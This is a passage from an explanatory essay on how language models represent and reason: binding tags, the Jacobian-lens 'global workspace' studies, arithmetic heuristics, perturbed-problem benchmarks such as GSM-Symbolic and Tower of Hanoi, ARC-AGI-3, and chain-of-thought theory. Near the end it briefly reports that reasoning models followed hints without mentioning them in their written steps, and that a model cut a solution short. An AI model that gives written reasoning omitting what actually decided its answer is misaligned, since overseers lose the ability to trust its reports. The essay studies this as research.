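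*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examined how language models retrieve paired items from a text. Suppose a text lists what twenty people drink, and the question is who drinks tea. A model could note that tea is in the seventh pair and retrieve the person from that pair. This positional method works well near the beginning and end of a list, but in the middle it identifies the pair only imprecisely. Across ten tasks, the paper found that nine models, with 2 to 72 billion weights, combined this method with two more precise ones. One uses the word "tea" to find its partner, and the other uses a direct pointer to the person's name.

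Three overlapping methods for one job are somewhat like the duplicated pieces that Kumar and colleagues call fracture. They also make interventions harder to interpret. If a researcher changes only the positional information, the model's answer may stay the same because the other two methods still lead to it. A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence that a model has no binding mechanism.

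### Keeping up with changes

Stories require more than matching pairs, because things change and not every character knows about it. Nikhil Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied stories in which two characters each fill a container, such as Bob filling a bottle with beer and Carla filling a cup with coffee. The model gives each character, container and drink a tag that records its order in the story. At the drink's position in the text, the model also stores the tags of the matching character and container. When asked what Bob thinks is in the bottle, the model uses the tags for Bob and the bottle to find the drink's tag, then uses that tag to fetch the word "beer". Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. If the story mentions that Carla can see Bob, the model uses another lookback to add his actions to her beliefs.

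Long series of changes are harder to track. Suppose someone shuffles three cups by switching two of them at a time, and does this eight times. As with the moves in Othello, a transformer can't spend one layer on each swap if the series is long. But it can work out the combined effect of swaps 1 and 2, of swaps 3 and 4, and so on, all at once, then keep combining the results in pairs until one remains. Eight swaps take three rounds of combining, and 1,000 swaps take ten.

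Belinda Li, Zifan Guo and Jacob Andreas (2025) found that language models trained on such problems learned something very close to this method. Some models first used a shortcut, which was to track whether the number of swaps was odd or even. This rules out half of the six possible orders of three cups, because three orders are possible only after an even number of swaps and the other three only after an odd number. Models that did not use the shortcut tended to generalise better. Both kinds of model had to work out the combined effect of a block of swaps, a part that could be inserted into any other series. Because Li, Guo and Andreas trained the models on this task, the result shows what such networks can learn but is weaker evidence of what they learn from ordinary training.

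### Roles instead of words

Someone who reads "mud cup mud, tin sea tin, fig hat" will probably continue with "fig". The three groups share no words, only the form A B A. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced how Llama3-70B finds rules of this kind. They identified three sets of attention heads, the separate attention calculations that run side by side in each layer:

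1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads turn words into variables, based on how the words relate to each other. "Mud" and "tin" both become A because each one comes back at the end of its group, while "cup" and "sea" become B.
2. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads continue the series of variables. After A B A, A B A, A B, the next is A.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads fetch the word that A stands for in the current group, which is "fig".

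A heuristic, "repeat the word before last", would also give "fig", so we can't tell from the answer alone which method the model uses. The heuristic doesn't involve variables. But if the model works as Yang and colleagues describe, changing the predicted variable from A to B in the middle layers should change the answer to "hat", and the same change should work for any other words.

This process depends on the form of a series and not on its content, which is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks couldn't have. Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning in neural networks depends on the emergence of symbolic mechanisms, which is a broad claim to base on one kind of puzzle in one model.

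A follow-up, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), trained networks from scratch on a similar task to see when such mechanisms appear. Networks trained with small vocabularies and few rules began by using first-order statistics, roughly how often individual items occur, much as the network that learned modular addition began by memorising its examples. With more training, they developed symbolic mechanisms. At least on this task, a network can move from crude statistics to something like variables through continued training, without a preference for symbols built into its design.

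### Replacing the middle step of an inference

To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model could work out that the state is Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced this inference inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found activity that stood for Texas, and when they replaced it with activity that stood for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. They also found that the model used a more direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one.

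A single example might be lucky. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a cheaper method that they could apply to many prompts. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they asked how a small change in the activity of a given layer would affect the model's tendency to produce that word, now or later in the text. They averaged the answer over 1,000 passages:

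J = average of ∂h(final layer) / ∂h(this layer)

Here h is an activation vector, and J is a matrix that translates small changes in this layer into changes in the last one. Combining J with the scores that the last layer gives to a word such as "spider" yields a direction in this layer that stands for "spider". Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Averaging across passages removes effects that a concept has only in one particular passage.

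Researchers can replace one concept with another by measuring how much of each is in the activation vector and swapping the two amounts. Suppose "spider" is the direction (1, 0, 0), "ant" is (0, 1, 0), and the model's activation vector is (5, 1, 7). After the swap, the vector is (1, 5, 7). The 7, which stands for everything else the vector represents, does not change.

| The model has to produce | Concept replaced | Result before | Result after |
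|---|---|---|---|
| The number of legs on the animal that spins webs | spider → ant | 8 | 6 |
| A line that rhymes with "night" | fight → light | "the coming fight" | "the morning light" |
| The opposite of "small", in Chinese | big → long (in English) | Chinese for "big" | Chinese for "long" |

The researchers replaced each word before it had appeared in the text. In the second example, the replacement also changed the word before the rhyme. The model had apparently picked the rhyme first and was choosing words that led up to it.

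Gurnee and colleagues then tested the method on 50 two-step questions, replacing each original concept with a random one from the same category. The model's top answer changed to the one that fitted the replacement in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are high, because merely disrupting the model would rarely produce the specific answer that fits the new concept, but the method still failed on at least 30% of the questions for every model.

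Another test shows more directly whether a concept is a recombinable part. If it is, the same replacement of France with China inside the model should change its answers about the capital, the language and the continent, and it did. But the test also covered 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. A symbol system would have succeeded in all 192 trials, while the model's replacements succeeded in only 76, or 101 when the researchers doubled the replacement's strength.

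Replacements worked best for countries and worst for number words, and they tended to fail when the J-lens had barely detected the original concept. The lens can only find concepts named by a single token, so it may miss the direction that a model uses. Some failures are probably due to the lens and others to the model, but this experiment doesn't show how many are due to each.

### Did the replacement work for the right reason?

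Critics usually object that a successful intervention changed the answer in some other way. Here, the direction for "spider" might contain a little of the direction for "8", in which case exchanging "spider" for "ant" would simply replace an 8 with a 6.

Neel Nanda, who leads research on the insides of language models at Google DeepMind, wrote *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026) at Anthropic's invitation. The review suggests that a model might complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is" without ever identifying France. "Champagne" could suggest a general Frenchness, "capital city" could suggest the kind of answer needed, and the two could add up to Paris in a single step. Replacing France inside the model would then change the answer only because it replaced the Frenchness.

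If either explanation were right, replacing the answer should work at about the same depth in the network as replacing the intermediate concept. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing the intermediate concept typically took effect about 17% earlier. Nanda thinks this makes the one-step explanation unlikely. But when he examined a reproduction of the experiment on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, he found some prompts on which replacing the answer worked about as well. Some inferences that appear to take two steps may therefore take only one, so researchers have to check each case.

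Gurnee and colleagues also located the intermediate concepts without the J-lens, by averaging the model's activity over prompts that implied the same concept in different words and asked different things about it. J-lens directions accounted for only 10–15% of the variance of the resulting vectors. Swapping only that part between two vectors changed the answer as predicted for 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping everything else did so for 28%. When the researchers swapped everything else and held the J-lens part at its original value, the figure fell to 6%. An ordinarily trained probe would therefore have found a vector that included the small part that mattered but was mostly irrelevant to the inference.

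### Information that a model has and doesn't use

One experiment shows how a probe can mislead. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, without naming the language. With a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared on the J-lens about equally often regardless of what the model had to do next. They then replaced the model's internal representation of Spanish with that of French. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence had been inserted.

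The representation of Spanish was present in every case, but the model used it only for some tasks. The model must have other information about Spanish that is good enough for writing in it. So asking whether a model uses a representation makes little sense without specifying the task.

The same was true of line lengths. The model broke lines in about the right places when continuing a text of fixed width, but no numbers appeared on the J-lens. Numbers did appear when it had to state the length of a line, and replacing the forties with the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it had to give only the first letter of the number, the same replacement changed its answer from F to S.

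Gurnee and colleagues compare this with the global workspace theory of the brain, which says that many specialised processes run separately and a small selection of information becomes available to all of them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example that people can't report how they keep their balance but can describe a plan to go shopping and reason about it. The comparison is about function, and the researchers take no position on whether the models experience anything.

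They also removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position in a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to produce. The strongest version of this removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. The model could still judge whether a review was positive, find an answer in a passage and choose the right answer in a multiple-choice exam. Most of its predictions of ordinary text stayed the same. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less if the model wrote out its steps, probably because it could then keep the intermediate results in the text.

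This is some of the best evidence that the two sides of the old debate describe different parts of what one network does. Much of text prediction seems to need none of these directions, while combining facts in a new way seems to depend on them. But tasks don't divide neatly along these lines. Performance on translation and sonnet writing also fell sharply, while performance on the exam questions, which might be expected to need reasoning, did not. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they can't predict which tasks will depend on the workspace.

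They also found the workspace in a base model, before any of the later training that turns a predictor into an assistant. This rules out reinforcement learning as its source, and they infer that next-token prediction is enough to produce it. They don't know how early in training the workspace appears or whether small models have one.

### How much structure is there?

Symbols are all-or-nothing, and the workspace shows some signs of being all-or-nothing too. Gurnee and colleagues fed Sonnet 4.5 sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a blend of two countries, for example 60% of one country's vector and 40% of the other's. In the early layers, the activity reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it jumped to one country or the other. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable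 Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also point out that a few J-lens directions tend to be very active while most are nearly inactive, as they would expect of a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the workspace theory, so they are well placed to judge the resemblance, but they are also likely to have an interest in finding one.

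For reasoning, symbols must be able to combine as well as be discrete. The J-lens lists active concepts, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", but doesn't show how they are combined. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the model organises its concepts further, perhaps by giving them roles, but leave that to later work. Binding tags are an obvious candidate for this organisation, but Feng and Steinhardt found them in other models, using other methods. No single account of how a model represents a whole thought therefore yet combines the evidence for separate concepts with the evidence for binding.

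The workspace also holds less than its roughly 25 active directions suggest, because many of them are related. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at any moment. With a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them were soon present, including those the model hadn't reached. It was evidently representing the concept "animals" through the names of many animals.

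*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares J-lens directions across different kinds of model and reports that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. It extends the result to video models. A rotation changes the numbers in the vectors but keeps the angles between them, so if "dog" is closer to "wolf" than to "chair" in one model, it should be in the other. This is a version of Craik's "similar relation-structure", found between two networks rather than between a network and the world. The agreement makes it less likely that the arrangement of concepts is an accident of one network, but it doesn't show that either network can rearrange those concepts.

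### Arithmetic

The strongest evidence for the opposite view comes from Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024), who found that language models do simple arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Each of the units that the models rely on responds to some pattern in the input, such as a number within a certain range, and raises the scores of the answers that match that pattern. No unit carries out addition, but the heuristics together account for most of the models' accuracy.

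Later work suggests that the bag of heuristics is more orderly than it first appeared. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One route estimated the rough size of the answer. Another used the last digits, since 6 plus 9 ends in 5. If the first route narrows the answer to the ten numbers from 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5. Neither route is enough on its own, but combining them gives the exact answer if the estimate is close enough.

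This also requires far less storage than memorising sums. There are 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another, but only 100 combinations of last digits. The same small table of last digits works for 36 + 59, 76 + 19 and 116 + 49. So a number's last digit and rough size are recombinable parts, although they aren't the parts children learn to add at school.

Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) found that several language models represent numbers along a helix, which gives each number a size and a position on several circles. The models add these numbers with something like the clock method that Nanda and colleagues found in their small network. This may be partly the same discovery as units that respond to sums ending in 5, because such a unit is responding to one position on a circle that repeats every ten numbers. Whether the unit is a heuristic or part of an algorithm depends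 on how reliably the other parts complete the calculation.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes research that found discrete representations of intermediate states in models working on multi-digit arithmetic problems. Gurnee and colleagues observed such states appearing in order as Opus 4.5 correctly solved (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down. On the J-lens, 21 came to the top about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the last few layers. Interventions confirmed that the model used the intermediate results at those depths, and Nanda notes that vectors found without the J-lens pointed to the same layers.

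A model can therefore pass a result from one step to the next as a separate part and still compute each result with a collection of heuristics. If so, its errors should often start within a step, when its estimate of the answer's size is too rough to identify the answer even with the last digit known. The later steps should then work correctly with the wrong number.

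## How language models reason when a problem is changed

Researchers change the details of a problem to test whether a language model reasons from a model of the problem or from associations with similar problems. For example, a tap running at 5 litres a minute fills a 60-litre tank in 12 minutes. Replacing the tank with a 60-litre barrel doesn't change the answer, but adding a leak that loses 2 litres a minute raises it to 20 minutes. Someone who pictures water flowing in and out should cope with both changes, while someone who has only learned to divide the volume by the rate will get the leaking tank wrong.

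Either result of such a test can mislead. A language model that answers "12 minutes" may have represented the tank well and overlooked the leak. One that answers "20 minutes" may have learned a separate rule for leaking tanks, which are common in textbooks. Ideally, the change would be absent from the training text and make the problem no harder for someone who understands it. This is difficult to arrange with commercial models because outsiders don't know what text the companies used. By contrast, researchers chose all the training routes for the taxi network that failed after a single unexpected turn.

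### Pulleys that lift nothing

Psychologists have long used pulley systems to study how people imagine machines at work. They usually ask about a system's mechanical advantage, which is how many times it multiplies the force of a pull. If four stretches of rope share the load, you can lift 100 kg with the effort that 25 kg would normally take. Some pulleys only redirect the rope, so counting pulleys gives a rough and often wrong estimate of the advantage.

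In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) tested Claude 3 Opus and three versions of GPT-4, including GPT-4o, on pulley systems. The models received code in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams, instead of pictures. The code gives the position of each rope, pulley and weight.

In the first task, the models had to state the mechanical advantage, from 1 to 5, of the pulley system in each of 810 diagrams. Each model received every diagram five times. Robertson and Wolff added pulleys that only redirected the rope, as well as decoy parts that had nothing to do with the system. They also varied the thickness of the rope, the size of the pulleys and the height of the ceiling, none of which affects the answer. The models gave the exact answer 23% to 26% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. But their estimates rose with the true value, most clearly for GPT-4o.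 The number of pulleys predicted the estimates best, while the thickness of the rope and the height of the ceiling had no detectable effect. The models had apparently picked out the relevant parts and then counted pulleys.

In the second task, the models compared each working system with a jumble of the same parts in random positions and chose which had the greater mechanical advantage. They chose the working system 80.7% of the time on average. Claude 3 Opus reached 92%, while GPT-4o, the best model on the first task, did worst here with 71%. The models' explanations were often wrong even when their choices were right. GPT-4's explanation for one correct choice, for example, was that the working system had "more pulleys", although both systems had three.

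For the third task, Robertson and Wolff replaced the jumbles with systems that looked properly connected but transferred no force to the weight. They tested only Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, whose average fell to 50.8%, about what guessing would give. GPT-4o scored 55%, slightly above chance, but it didn't tend to get the same pairs right when the two diagrams changed places, as it should have if it had understood some of the systems.

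Robertson and Wolff call this use of world models brittle because it let the language models notice disorder but not work out whether a pull on the rope would reach the weight. The change is like filing a few teeth off Sloman's gears, because both can stop one part from moving the next. The language models may not have had world models at all, since a heuristic such as "the parts of a working machine line up" would identify most of the jumbles.

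The third task may also have been harder than necessary. The prompt asked which system would move the block with less force, which implies that both can move it, and didn't mention that one might not work. Robertson and Wolff didn't give the task to people, many of whom would struggle to follow a rope through a list of coordinates. The newest model in the study dates from November 2024, so the results are better evidence of what a heuristic can achieve than of what current models can do.

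### New numbers and irrelevant remarks

*GSM-Symbolic* is a well-known study of how language models handle changed school arithmetic problems. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of such problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They also made harder versions with extra clauses, and versions with a remark that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem with such a remark, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

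The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 25 models:

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models can't reason logically and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. The drops in accuracy after names and numbers are changed only weakly support this. For o1-preview, the drop is about three questions in a hundred. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models, none of them OpenAI's, with a method that accounts for differences in difficulty between questions. Only eight showed a statistically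 significant change. The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which explained the change in four of the eight. For five of the eight, the effect disappeared whenever the researchers laid out the worked examples in the prompt differently. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results aren't significant under a test that some critics prefer.

The irrelevant remarks are a more serious problem, and Długosz and colleagues didn't retest them. A drop from 87% to 22% can't be a statistical accident. Anyone who imagines the kiwis will realise that small ones still count, while a heuristic such as "subtract the number that comes after *but*" produces exactly the error that o1-mini made. Mirzadeh and colleagues noticed that models similarly tended to turn the word "discount" into a multiplication whatever the context. Some models did no better even when given eight worked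 solutions to the same question with other numbers and no remark.

Part of the drop may come from how the models interpret the questioner's intent. School problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so a pupil might also try to factor in the five small kiwis. Another question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The expected answer ignores the donation, but o1-preview and o1-mini took it into account, which is an understandable reading. The study didn't test people for comparison. By 2024, the strongest models were already much less vulnerable than the small ones, and they handled extra clauses well.

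### Taller towers

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. She can move only one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving a tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, but the rules and the method stay the same. Someone who understands the method should therefore be able to solve a tower of any height, given enough patience.

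Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models at Apple, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. These models write a long chain of thought before they answer. Claude solved Tower of Hanoi puzzles with five disks almost every time, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and was close to zero beyond that. The models also wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles than on slightly easier ones, although they were well below their token limit. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Most models failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves.

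Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, objected that tall towers test whether a model will write out a long list. One model had ended a Hanoi solution early with "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". But length limits can't explain most of the failures. By Lawsen's own estimate of 10 tokens a move, twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens, and Shojaee and colleagues at Apple allowed 64,000. Lawsen accepts that accuracy collapsed well before the limit but argues that the models cut their answers short anyway. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first illegal move usually came early, around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, so the models were making mistakes and not just stopping.

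Those mistakes needn't mean that a model lacks the method. Suppose it gets each move right 99.5% of the time, whatever the height of the tower:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

The model is no worse at any single move, even though this looks like a sudden collapse. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports that such small random errors explain the results of a similar test, in which models had to write the first moves for ten disks. The disks had shuffled labels, so a memorised solution wouldn't work.

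A constant error rate doesn't fit Apple's results, however. A model that typically fails around move 40 makes about one mistake in 40 moves, and at that rate it would solve five disks less than half the time. Claude's moves, including the early ones, must have become less reliable as the towers grew. Random token choice doesn't explain the failures either, since DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse when Shojaee and colleagues switched it off. Models may work through a short solution carefully in their chain of thought but write out a long one with less checking, which would also fit the drop in the amount of reasoning.

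Lawsen also pointed out that Apple had penalized models for failing to solve impossible puzzles. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those cases, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than twelve disks, and they note that the failures with three pairs remain.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable crossings. It reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. That puzzle is long but simple, because a boat for four lets every pair stay together. Two pairs cross and one comes back, and after 98 rounds of this a last crossing finishes the puzzle in 197 moves. The hardest cases were four or five pairs with a boat for three, where pairs have to separate and the solver has to look ahead. The number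 of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle requires.

Lawsen's most constructive suggestion was to ask models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks, instead of a list of all 32,767 moves. Several models did so very accurately, though in only a few trials. This shows that they can state the method, but such programs are so common in textbooks that the models may only be recalling one.

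Newer models may still have this problem. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, the newest of which were GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku and the Rubik's Cube. It reports that accuracy was high on small puzzles but often fell by more than 50% beyond a certain size. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help, and success with one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to others.

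They conclude that the models rely on brittle heuristics, because they expect a genuine reasoner's accuracy to fall gradually as puzzles get larger. Their own analysis of the Tower of Hanoi undermines this argument, since it includes the same calculation as the table above, in which a fixed rate of small errors produces a steep fall. They also define the point of collapse as the size at which accuracy falls fastest, and any declining curve has such a point. Performance on one puzzle did not carry over to another, which is better evidence for their conclusion. All six models are older than the leading ones of autumn 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra.

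### Where the disks are

Someone solving a physical Tower of Hanoi can look at the disks instead of remembering where they are. A model that writes a list of moves has to work out the disks' positions from everything it has written so far, unless it also writes the positions down.

Researchers can give that job to a program outside the model. In one of the methods that *LEAD* (2026) compares, the model receives the rules, the best strategy and the current position, and produces only the next move and the resulting position. It then continues from the new position without seeing its earlier reasoning. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, and according to its title solves it without an error. If models can execute steps that reliably, their collapse on eight disks can't come from an inability to represent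 a disk or a legal move.

Supplying the position doesn't always help. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also gave Gemini the current position and asked for only a few moves at a time, and it still failed at around eight disks. Gemini had to work out how far into the solution it was, whereas the models in *LEAD* were given the strategy. Two copies of Gemini taking turns did even worse. They mostly avoided illegal moves but often moved back and forth between the same positions endlessly. So a model can have the correct position and follow the rules but still fail to keep to a plan.

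### Games without instructions

Apple's puzzles come with their rules and may appear many times in a model's training data. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to discover by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. This requires building a model of an unfamiliar system and using it to choose actions, which is close to what Craik had in mind. Heuristics about familiar games are much less useful here.

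People can solve all the games. According to the foundation, the best AI system scored about 0.5% when the test came out. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which connects every company's model to the games in the same way. The same model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for deciding what stays in the text the model receives. The foundation uses the lower score to compare GPT-6 Astra with other models.

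What GPT-6 Astra learned in training was the same in both tests, so it can't explain the difference. The model might discover on turn 12 that blue tiles open doors and need this fact on turn 150. If the fact is no longer in the text given to the model by then, or is hard to find in a long record of earlier moves, the model has to rediscover it or play without it. The same model plays better with a harness that keeps the fact available.

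A good part of the representation a player needs may be in the managed text rather than in the network's activity. That would still be a representation with recombinable parts, since anyone could delete the note about blue tiles and leave the rest alone. But the network has to work out from a few moves that blue tiles open doors, and then see what follows, which is the hardest part. No system of notes can do this by itself, and GPT-6 Astra evidently does it quite often even with the standard harness.

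Neither score shows what kind of model of the game the system has built. Changing a rule mid-game, for example by making blue tiles close doors, could reveal more. A system that represents each rule separately should revise the changed rule and keep using the others, while a system that had only found a successful series of moves would have to start again.

### Marcus's argument

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks fail on changed problems because they lack robust models of the world, and that researchers should explicitly build in such models. One of his early examples is a network trained to copy binary numbers using only even numbers, which all end in 0. When given 1111, the network produced 1110 instead of the 1111 that most people would expect.

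The network's training explains this. Back-propagation changes a connection in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from. The input unit for the last digit was always off during training, so its connections never changed, while the output unit for that digit learned to stay off. The network had learned to copy each of the other digits separately and had no general copying operation to apply to a new position.

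Marcus makes the same kind of argument about language models. For example, a model can recite the rules of chess and discuss famous openings, then make an illegal move mid-game. Marcus argues that a system with a robust model of the game wouldn't fail in situations a beginner could handle. Robertson and Wolff mention a similar case in Go, where programs that play better than any person lost to simple tactics that wouldn't beat a human amateur.

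The copying example no longer applies to the best networks. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so it doesn't have to learn to copy each digit separately. Yang and colleagues also found a mechanism in Llama3-70B that fetches a word by its role, whatever the word is. Newer models have passed many other tests that older ones failed. GPT-4 can solve addition problems about geese as well as pencils, o1-preview's accuracy fell very little when questions had two more clauses, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to 62.7% in six months.

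Marcus could answer that companies train on the kinds of problems that critics publish, so a model may pass an old test without having the general ability. That worry is reasonable for the kiwi and tower problems, but it is harder to apply to games that a player has to work out from scratch, provided that the test games are really new to the model.

People also fail when problems change, as they did on the compass problems. Few people could list 255 moves of the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake if they had no disks or paper. Such failures alone therefore can't show that language models lack something people have. They might if changes to a task hurt the models more than they hurt people, as happened in a 2024 study by Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell that Robertson and Wolff cite. That study is two years old, and researchers would need to repeat it with current models.

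Marcus's argument about reliability is stronger than his argument about what is inside a network. A system that follows the rules for thirty moves and breaks them on the next is unreliable. But the Othello network trained on tournament games sometimes chose illegal moves even though a probe could read most of the board from its activations. When it chose an illegal move, the network may have represented the board slightly wrong, or it may have represented the board correctly and not used that information.

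## Written steps, programs and formal proofs

A language model that writes out its steps can keep recombinable parts in its text as well as in its internal representations. Craik thought that written symbols help people partly because brains forget things. Writing can help a transformer for another reason, because it can perform only a limited number of computational steps before it produces its next token.

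### Following five cups

Someone lines up five cups, ABCDE, and moves them according to a list of instructions. L moves the first cup to second place, the second to third and the third to first. R does the same with the last three places, so the third cup moves to fourth place, the fourth to fifth and the fifth to third. From ABCDE, L followed by R gives CAEBD, but R followed by L gives EABCD. Because the order matters, you can't find out where the cups end up by counting the Ls and Rs. But it's easy on paper if you write down the new line-up after each instruction, because each step then needs only the latest line-up and the next instruction, however long the list is.

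A transformer that answers immediately has to do all this in its layers. A longer list gives it more positions to process side by side, but no more layers. Even combining neighbouring moves in pairs, as some networks learned to do with three cups, takes 20 rounds for a million moves, so a long enough list will always need more rounds than the network has layers. (With three cups, there are cleverer methods that need only a fixed number of layers for a list of any length. Nobody knows of one for five.)

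Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much writing helps. Without it, transformers can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰, which roughly means problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve. Tracking the five cups is outside this class unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. With writing, what a transformer can do depends on how the number of written tokens grows with the length of the input, n:

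| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Perhaps slightly more, though they found no concrete problem where it helps |
| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can, including the five cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

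The proof shows that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. Each token records what the machine wrote on its tape and which way it moved. To find out what is on the current square, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the machine's position, then looks back for the last token it wrote when the machine was there, so the text serves as the machine's memory. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that transformers can imitate any Turing machine if there is no limit on how much they write.

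These proofs assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified network. They also show only that suitable weights exist, and training might not find them.

### Does the answer depend on the steps?

Five cups moved by L and R can end up in 60 different orders. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on an equivalent problem, in which each instruction was one of 60 rearrangements. Four-layer transformers that wrote down every intermediate result were always right, even with 128 instructions. When the researchers replaced the written results with filler or random tokens, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing.

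Other transformers had to answer without writing out intermediate steps, although in training they received the correct intermediate result at every position. Those with two layers could follow about 8 instructions, those with four about 30, and those with eight about 110. Adding layers therefore lets a network follow more instructions, but the number is still limited by its depth.

Some failures in the study don't come from this limit. Transformers that wrote down only every second result, or fewer, did no better than guessing, although combining two instructions should be easy for a network that can follow 30. Training evidently didn't find weights that combine them. The limit doesn't explain the larger models' failures either. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, was right 62% of the time with four instructions when it could write its steps, but no Qwen3 model got more than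 3% right without writing steps. A model that size must have enough layers for four instructions. The models also did equally badly on a version of the task that works like adding hours on a clock, which a single pass can do in principle.

He and colleagues then tested open reasoning models on competition mathematics. Replacing the written steps with filler reduced accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points, but shuffling the sentences of the chain of thought changed it by at most 4.5 points. The models therefore seem to search the chain for the sentence that contains the answer, rather than work through the argument again. On one set of problems, the first half of Qwen3-32B's chain already contained the answer in 38% of cases, and the model got 33% right when it received only that half.

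Erasing the chain therefore shows that the model has worked out the answer by the end, but not which earlier steps it needed. A better test is to change one step and let the model continue. If someone changes CAEBD to CAEDB, a model that relies on its written line-ups should carry the mistake forward. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic inserted mistakes into written reasoning and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks.

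Written steps can also leave out what decided the answer. When Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions in 2025, reasoning models often followed a hint without mentioning it. This is compatible with the theorems. They require the text to carry the intermediate results in some form when a problem needs more sequential steps than the model's layers can perform, but the text doesn't have to be readable or show what decided the answer.

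### Writing a program and running it

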